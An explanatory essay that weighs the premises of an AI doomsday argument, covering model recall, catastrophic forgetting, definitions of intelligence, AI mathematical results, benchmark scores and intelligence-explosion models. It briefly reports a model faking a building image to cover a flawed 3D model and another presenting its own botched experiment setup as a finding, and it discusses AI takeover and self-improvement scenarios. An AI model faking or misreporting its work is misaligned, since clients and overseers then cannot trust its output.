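A search tool makes up for some gaps in recall. HalluHard, a test by Swiss and German researchers, asks 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and follows each with two more. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, gave incorrect information in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. On the research questions, search cut faulty references from 39% to 7%, but 30% of claims were still not supported by the source, down from 84%. A model can find the right document and still misreport it, though newer models are likely to score better.

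A model doesn't have to compress text in the conversation to a third of a bit per word, because it can process every token. Claude Fable 5.2 can process a million tokens at once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is about 750,000 words, or eight long novels, which would take a person 50 hours to read. It is still less than a ten-millionth of a ten-trillion-word training set, and processing it doesn't change the model's weights.

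### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

The obvious way to make a model retain new material is to train it on that material, but this can destroy what it learned earlier. If a company trains a finished model further on Spanish text alone, many of the weights that change also help to predict English. Because the new text contains no English, the training program doesn't measure or correct the damage. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

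Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed forgetting in a model of two million weights that learned four tasks in turn, including adding three-digit numbers and sorting their digits. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The forgetting disappeared when the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task, had the copy generate examples of the old tasks, and mixed these into the training data.

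This method, called replay, is an old idea, but it used to require keeping the original data. A language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2, a Meta model with about a billion weights, only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text much like its training data, such as the start of a medical trial report, a piece about Cinderella, and some computer code. They replayed such text while teaching the model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Replay requires extra computation, because in most of their experiments the model processed a batch of old material alongside every batch of new.

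Replay doesn't work when the weights are nearly full. The researchers trained a model of six million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, and after that it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A similar model trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without that loss. A trillion-weight model trained on ten trillion words, or about 13 tokens per weight, probably has room left. Its training text far exceeds its capacity, but a model that goes through most passages only once picks up little from each. Small models are more likely to be full, since companies train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

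Studies of somewhat larger models have found similar results. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Adam Ibrahim and colleagues in which a small amount of replay kept losses close to negligible in a model of ten billion weights. It also cites a finding that some apparent forgetting is a failure of recall, in which the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task. The effect of size is less clear. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less when they start from the same level of performance. Another study that Hou and colleagues cite found that larger models forget more, at sizes between one and seven billion weights, though this may be because they had more to lose.

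Overwriting therefore looks like a manageable problem rather than a fixed limit on neural networks. That removes one obstacle to models that keep learning while in use.

### How human memory compares

People forget most of what they take in. In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, tested himself, and found that he forgot more than half within an hour. People remember meaningful material for longer, but few adults could still pass the exams they took at 18.

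False answers are a fault in chatbots, but people also misremember with confidence. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash and asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, 32% of this group remembered broken glass, which the film did not show, against 14% of those whose question used "hit".

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated, from experiments on memory for material including text and pictures, that an adult retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The trillion-weight model's 450 gigabytes are 3,600 times that. The comparison favors the model because it compares the most a model could store with what a person actually retains, and because Landauer's tests didn't cover skills such as cooking or riding a bicycle. Still, the difference in how much each has read would suggest a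 ratio of roughly this size, in the thousands.

People are far better than AI models at retaining what they learn from a single event. Someone who hears once that a friend has died doesn't need to hear it again, and a child who touches a hot stove remembers it for years. A single training document often leaves almost no trace in a model's weights.

In 1995, James McClelland and colleagues proposed that brains manage this with two memory systems. In their theory, the hippocampus records an event quickly and reactivates it later, partly during sleep, so that the slower cortex can absorb it without overwriting older memories. A language model also has a quick store, the text it is processing, and a slow one, its weights. But nothing from the text reaches the weights until a company collects it and trains the model on it.

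### What the first premise can claim

The premise holds for breadth. A model that correctly answers 68% of hard questions across law, medicine, business and software from its weights alone recalls more than any one person plausibly could. A person with a search engine can find most of the same facts, but more slowly than a model with the same search engine.

The claim that AI models surpass people at recall doesn't hold if recall means having the training text on file, or reliably separating what one knows from what one doesn't. It also doesn't hold for events. A person who has worked in an office for a month remembers things about it that a model with frozen weights has to look up in its notes each morning.

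The doomsday argument depends more on breadth of knowledge than on perfect memory, because its next premise is about combining facts from many fields, which is a harder test of recall than a quiz. Suppose treating a disease depends on combining a little-known result in veterinary medicine with another in materials chemistry. Nobody looking for the treatment will ask about either result, so the model has to recall both unprompted, and Calderon and colleagues found that rare facts are the hardest to retrieve. Models can retrieve many of these facts when they reason before answering, so a model's usable knowledge depends both on how much it has stored and on how well it reasons.

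## Whether knowing more amounts to being more intelligent

The second premise is that AI's wide knowledge makes it, or will make it, more intelligent than people. Knowledge is information that a person or machine can draw on, and skill is how well they do a particular task. Someone can know the rules of chess, its history and the names of all the openings, and still lose to a ten-year-old who plays every day. Intelligence is harder to define. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions, and a model with wide knowledge does well by some of them and badly by others.

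### Achieving goals or learning quickly

In 2007, Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter condensed many of these definitions into one. They wrote that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything, such as a game or a market, that responds to what the agent does and gives it a score.

They also gave a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate. It multiplies the agent's expected score in each environment by 2^(−*K*) and adds up the results. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so an environment whose program is one bit longer counts half as much. Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure for finding *K*.

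François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill. He argued that developers can give a system a high level of skill at almost any task by supplying enough practice or enough built-in rules. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs his tests, describes the goal as a system that can solve novel problems it was not designed or trained to solve.

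Suppose a model has practiced nine jobs for a million hours each and now scores 90% on them, but only 10% on an unpracticed tenth. A person new to all ten starts at 20% on each and reaches 80% after 20 hours of practice per job. If the jobs count equally, the model averages 82% to the practiced person's 80%, so it is ahead on a test in the spirit of Legg and Hutter. The person is far ahead on Chollet's measure, because they gained three points per hour of practice while the model gained less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

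Language models resemble the model with the nine jobs. They need far more words than a child does to learn language, and needing that extra practice makes them less intelligent by Chollet's definition.

Legg and Hutter's definition, which measures how well a system achieves goals across many environments, matters more for the doomsday argument. A chess player who loses to a computer has still lost, however many games the computer practiced. But Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, matters when a system faces something new, as it would if it tried to take over the world, because nobody has a training set for that.

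### A perfect encyclopedia, a fast thinker and a million people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished three ways a mind could far exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together achieve far more than any existing organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

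An encyclopedia that contained every known fact and no errors would have no goals and learn nothing, so it would score zero whether intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals or as the ability to learn. It would make its readers more capable, but it could not answer a question that nobody had answered before.

Someone who thought a thousand times faster than normal would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. She could learn a language over a weekend and would be superhuman at any purely mental task. But a two-week laboratory experiment would feel to her like 38 years. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of a book by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that progress in biology, war and politics often depends more on real-world trials than on brainpower. Her advantage in those fields would be much smaller than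 a thousandfold.

A million average people can do a lot if the work can be divided into parts, such as checking every street in a country for potholes. Other work, such as playing chess, can't be divided this way. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. Kasparov won, even though several strong young players advised his opponents.

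AI systems can already combine speed with numbers. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents working together. Ten thousand agents of average ability would probably have failed. But if each agent is as good as a strong specialist, the group could do things that no person can, even if none of the agents is a quality superintelligence.

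### Is there one scale to be ahead on?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence isn't a single quantity. Minds have many separate abilities, and each kind of mind has a different mix of them. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but this doesn't make squirrels more intelligent than people. The mathematician Klainerman similarly asks whether the chess program AlphaZero is more intelligent than the engineers who built it.

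Comparisons between models give Kelly some support. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 to Fable's 167 in software engineering, so which of the two is more intelligent depends on the task.

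*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) treats intelligence as a judgment about how well something copes with a particular situation. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as our species, without anything like general intelligence. If the aim is to last, they have done better than we have. Yet people now largely decide whether horseshoe crabs survive, and the crabs have no such power over people. Those who warn about AI worry that it could gain the same one-sided power over humans.

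Such a relationship doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. One country can conquer another without being better at everything. If AI became better than people at research, hacking, persuasion and planning, its weaknesses elsewhere would hardly matter, as Pachocki argued. But Kelly's argument does mean that calling AI "more intelligent" doesn't settle everything else. Anyone who defends the second premise has to name the tasks at which AI will be better and check each one.

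### A formula that nobody had written down

Open problems in mathematics are the clearest test, since their answers can't come from memory. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. On November 20 he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

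The Jacobian result is the easiest to follow. The conjecture is about rules that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A rule for three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, sends each point in space to a point in space, and the question is whether two different points can land on the same spot.

The Jacobian determinant at a point is a number that measures how much the rule stretches a tiny region around that point. If the determinant is zero, the rule squashes the region flat. If it is never zero, points that are close together always land in different places, but distant points might still land in the same place. For example, a driver going up the spiral ramp of a parking garage keeps moving to new spots on the floor plan until, after one full turn, she is directly above where she started.

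The conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, was that nothing like this can happen if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Over the decades mathematicians published several proofs, all of them flawed. Baez (2026) posted the rule that refutes it:

- First new number: *y*²(3*xy* + 4)(*xy* + 1) + *z*(*xy* + 1)³
- Second new number: 3*xy*²(3*xy* + 4) + 3*xz*(*xy* + 1)² + *y*
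- Third new number: 2*x* − *x*³*z* − 3*x*²*y*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the rule doubles the volume of every region and turns it into its mirror image. If the conjecture were true, no two points could be sent to the same point, but these three are.

| *x* | *y* | *z* | Where the point lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |

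Anyone can check the table by hand. For example, the third new number for the second point is 2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the result with a proof-checking program.

Finding the rule was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao of UCLA thought it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the rule by brute force. Three formulas of this size can have up to 360 coefficients (the numbers that multiply each term) in total. If each could be any whole number from −12 to 12, the number of possible rules would have more than 500 digits.

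The rule couldn't have come from memory either, since no document contained it. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after a Claude model found the counterexample, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture beforehand. Answering from memory, Claude wrongly said that there was no counterexample and that the problem remained open, presumably because its training text predated the discovery.

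People still contributed. Ramos and colleagues note that Alpöge's announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

### Old ideas and new ones

A skeptic can accept that these answers are new and still think the models only rearrange human ideas, and there is some evidence for this. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said the proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had never put together, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

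This is also the best evidence that wide knowledge contributes to intelligence. Someone who knows ten techniques can try 45 pairs of them, and someone who knows a thousand can try almost 500,000. Most pairs are useless, so the reasoner also needs a good sense of which ones to try, which an encyclopedia lacks even though it contains all the techniques.

Keating's first impression was that the full Riemann proof was completely different. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the starting point, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote, crediting it with tens of surprising steps. The proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two specialist organizations certified it within a day, as Mint reported in *Two separate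 maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

Klainerman, writing about the results of September and October, argues that solving problems isn't the highest form of mathematics. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His concepts spread throughout mathematics, while Abel's proof was largely forgotten. Klainerman sees no evidence that AI can do what Galois did. He says training rewards a model for reaching a goal that somebody has set, and he asks what goal could have led to calculus or the theory of evolution.

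Mathematicians have had the Riemann proof for two weeks, too little time to know whether it contains an idea of that kind. Klainerman's standard is also very high. Abel was one of the great mathematicians of his century, and almost no living mathematician has created a theory as important as Galois's. An AI that could match Abel but not Galois would fall short of I. J. Good's machine, which had to surpass everyone "however clever", but it would still be better at mathematics than nearly everybody.

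### Learning games without instructions

Chollet built the ARC-AGI series of tests around his definition of intelligence. The first two versions use puzzles with colored grids. The third uses small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes trials with 458 people on 135 of these games, and people can solve all of them.

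In May 2026 the leading models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows some later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
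| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game, which it used to record where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves it planned next. It needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. But its score depended on memory. It scored 62.7% when the testing software kept only the notes it chose to write down, and close to 100% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

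GPT-6 came eight weeks after GPT-5.6. The world's stock of text barely grew in that time, so Astra probably didn't improve by knowing more facts. It may have become better at learning, or it may have practiced. A commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, predicted that a perfect score on a game-based test would mean nothing, because companies beat such tests by training models on large collections of similar games.

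The scores of Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, make that suspicion reasonable. It does very well on both sets of grid puzzles and fails at the games, so high marks on the older tests evidently don't reflect a general ability to learn. Outsiders can't rule out that the same is true of GPT-6 and ARC-AGI-3. Counting moves doesn't help, because the count covers only moves within the game, while Chollet's definition includes all earlier practice. (People also come to the games with earlier practice, including a childhood of playing with things.)

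ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings. One informal trial also suggests that models can handle something new. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School describes it in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on his blog One Useful Thing. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, for which, as far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. The model read the code of the keyboard's own apps, worked out how to control the lights and the knob, and wrote six games that ran the first time.

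### Paid work

Most jobs are less clearly defined than playing a game or proving a theorem. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

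In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% on real-life work tasks, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

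Even the best model therefore fails on most projects, and a client would resent some of the failures. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that on one architecture job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building when its 3D model was flawed. The same article reports that AI judges rated GPT-5.5's work almost three times too highly, so models also have trouble recognizing bad work.

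However, the index measures the AI against a specialist in each field. A single architect doing all 240 projects, including the animation and the audio, would probably fail on most of them too. A system that scores 41% matches professionals on about four in ten projects across many trades, which may already be more than any one person could do.

Epoch AI instead tested models on tasks from its own office, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard on any task. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's capability index. In an October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65% of what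 the graders looked for.

An average of 65% is less useful than it sounds, because someone still has to find and fix the rest. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models but capped their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas a careful student would have suspected the setup.

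Epoch's result of zero tasks partly reflects how it runs the test. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If the testers drop each task that models master, the test will always consist of tasks they fail. The result shows that some ordinary office work is still beyond the best models, but not how much.

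### Why theorems come before office work

An AI that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis might still misread its own botched experiment. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mollick calls this unevenness "jagged AGI".

The most likely explanation is that models can train on large numbers of proofs and games that a computer checks automatically. An expert may need a day to judge whether a research plan is worth pursuing, and experts disagree. Hong and colleagues found the same split on a smaller scale, with models doing better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

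Models are improving even at work that only people can judge, so their progress doesn't depend entirely on answers that can be checked automatically. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, rose sixteenfold in thirteen months. Models are still worse at office work than at proving theorems, but this looks more like a delay than a permanent limit, although nobody knows how long it will last for the hardest kinds of judgment.

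The second premise is weak as an inference from knowledge to intelligence. A system can have knowledge of almost everything and still be unable to use it, and the largest recent gains probably came from training in how to reason and act. Wide knowledge does contribute in part, by giving a good reasoner more to combine. The premise is much stronger as a prediction that AI will become more intelligent than people. AI has already solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and it is catching up quickly from far behind at paid work.

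How much this matters for the danger depends on which tasks can be checked. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Hacking is also testable, since a program can check whether a break-in worked, but no program can check in advance whether a plan to deceive a government will keep working for five years.

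## Whether AI that improves AI would leave people far behind

The third premise goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the "ultraintelligent machine". Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be a better designer than the people who built it. It could therefore build a better machine than itself, and its successor could do the same. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

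The argument is incomplete because each machine could improve on its maker without any machine ever getting far ahead of the first. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. No machine would ever be as much as 22% better than the first.

### Chalmers's version

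In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument to show readers where it might fail. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
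3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He added "absent defeaters" to each premise, which allows for a war, a ban, or machines whose goals don't lead them to build better ones.

For (1), he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. For (2), he argued that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend to produce greater intelligence. Having a child produces a human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to get a child ten times as clever. A company training a neural network, however, can use more data, more chips or a better learning procedure.

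To close Good's gap in step (3), Chalmers needs what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains don't shrink. Ten steps multiply intelligence by 2.6, and a hundred by almost 14,000.

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, and other abilities that improve along with it. It doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for the self-improving ability. If a machine kept getting better at AI research and at nothing else, that would be an explosion of a sort, but people would have much less to fear from it.

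His evidence for proportionality was thin. He compared Alan Turing with an average person and observed that a modest difference in intelligence went with an enormous difference in the machines each could design. The philosopher David Thorstad replied in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single comparison between two people. It may be some evidence about the first machine slightly more intelligent than Turing, but it is very weak evidence about the fiftieth generation after it.

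### Doublings that get shorter or longer

How quickly AI improves AI depends on how long each improvement takes compared with the last. The table shows the total time for later doublings of AI capability in three cases, assuming the first takes one year.

| Number of doublings | Each takes half as long as the last | All take the same time | Each takes 20% longer than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
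| 3 | 1.75 years | 3 years | 3.6 years |
| 5 | 1.94 years | 5 years | 7.4 years |
| 10 | 1.998 years | 10 years | 26 years |
| 20 | 1.999998 years | 20 years | 187 years |

In the halving case, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into two years. The same thing happens whenever each doubling takes a fixed fraction *q* of the time the last one took, with *q* below 1. If the first doubling takes *T*, all of them together take *T*/(1 − *q*), which is 10*T* when *q* is 0.9.

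No real process can follow this to the end. The 21st doubling in the halving case would take 30 seconds, and nobody can train a large model that fast. The mathematics describes growth that speeds up until it meets some limit, but the formula does not show where that limit is.

If each doubling of capability takes 20% longer than the last, growth slows but never stops. If the first doubling takes a year, capability multiplies by about (1 + 0.2*t*)^3.8 after *t* years. A thousandfold increase then takes 26 years, which seems manageable. If the first doubling took a month, the same increase would take only 26 months, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

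### Whether ideas get harder to find

Which column of the table applies depends on how much more research each doubling of capability requires than the one before, and how much faster research goes once capability has doubled. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one.

Assume for now that AI does all the research and that doubling its capability doubles the speed of research. If every doubling requires the same amount of work, each takes half as long as the last. If each requires twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes the same time. If each requires 2.4 times as much work as the last, each takes 20% longer than the one before.

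Thorstad's best-known objection is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied how much research several fields need to keep improving. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

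The figure weakens Good's argument less than it seems to. An 18-fold rise over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 15% more research than the last. Chip progress stayed steady because the number of researchers grew only about 15% per doubling. If the research workforce had doubled every time the chips did, each doubling would have taken less than 60% as long as the last. An explosion can still happen as ideas get harder to find, provided that the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers might multiply as chips improve.

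AI software may not behave like chips, and the evidence about it is weaker. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought guess how much research each doubling of software efficiency requires compared with the last. Converted to the terms used here, their range is 1.2 to 5.7 times as much, with a best guess of about 1.8. Values below 2 imply an explosion and values above 2 a slowdown, so their range allows for both.

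Thorstad also objects that computing power has grown exponentially while its benefits have often grown only linearly. Chess programs, for example, need several times more computing power for each fixed gain in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. This answers the objection, but it also means that Chalmers's "10% more intelligent" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a scale.

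### What faster researchers still have to wait for

The calculation so far assumed that doubling AI's capability doubles the speed of research. Thorstad thinks bottlenecks will prevent this, because the slowest necessary step in a process limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half on everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a week's work takes 55% of a week, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast.

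A bottleneck can make progress slow down instead of speed up, even if ideas become harder to find at the same rate. Davidson and Houlden's best guess is that each doubling requires 1.8 times the work of the last. If research speed also doubles each time, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, and the total time is finite however many doublings there are. If a bottleneck limits the rise in research speed to 50% each time, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before (1.8/1.5 = 1.2).

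Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, models how experiments limit the advantage of greater intelligence. In his model, intelligence determines which hypothesis a researcher tests next, but not how long the test takes. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is worth testing. A perfect researcher always picks a good one. A weaker researcher recognizes a good one 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random, so 19% of their picks are good (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). The perfect researcher is then about five times as fast, and would never be more than ten times as fast even if good hypotheses were much rarer.

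In Luuk's simulations, a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one, and even the perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This is a strong argument against a machine mastering nanotechnology in a weekend. It is a weaker one against AI that improves AI, since most of that research consists of running programs, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work has weaker bottlenecks. His model also leaves out the time a good scientist can save by inventing quicker tests or by predicting a result well enough to skip the experiment.

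Computing power is the scarce resource in AI research. A new training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it on a large one can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI moved work on its strongest model, Astra, into more secure environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of chips devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. This suggests that the company's researchers had other experiments waiting for computing power.

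Nobody knows how much these limits reduce the gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. Anthropic's own estimate implied roughly 40. A feedback loop should come much sooner if the true figure is near five than if it is near 40.

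Thorstad's most general complaint is that accelerating growth over many generations would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs strong evidence. Most growth that looks explosive at first, such as that of bacteria in a dish, soon reaches a limit. He is right that Good and Chalmers supplied too little evidence for an increase of several orders of magnitude, but the doomsday argument may not need one that large. Five doublings followed by a permanent halt would fall short of an explosion, but would still produce machines 32 times as capable as those that started the process, on whatever scale the doublings were measured.

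### Where 25 researchers disagreed

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The rest came from other businesses and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Eleven cited computing power as a limit, and five cited data.

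Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path, in which models get good at coding, then at machine learning, and then surpass people at it. One thought the threshold would come when a model could reliably judge its own answers, because human time would then no longer limit research. Academics more often expected major obstacles. A PhD student argued that ideas that could change a field are very hard to evaluate, because often nobody can predict their importance, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than the rare exceptions. Fifteen participants, both optimists and skeptics, distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

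The participants also had explanations for one another's views. Company researchers said they had watched up close as earlier objections failed, but also that firm believers often choose to join the companies. Academics said that skepticism is part of their culture, and one person thought that talk of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Skeptics noted that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors.

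The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many people hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and some of those who agreed had already published on self-improvement or were recommended by other participants. The interviews also predate most of the measurements that now exist.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic counted

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous fall. OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

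By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labor for every one of human labor. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

The figure of 3.1 measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours pursuing a mistake adds as much to it as one that spends the same time finding an important bug. The agents also needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

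OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. This probably understates the agents' influence on plans, because OpenAI counted tokens, and a one-sentence decision to drop a project uses far fewer tokens than the thousands of lines of code needed to build it. But OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

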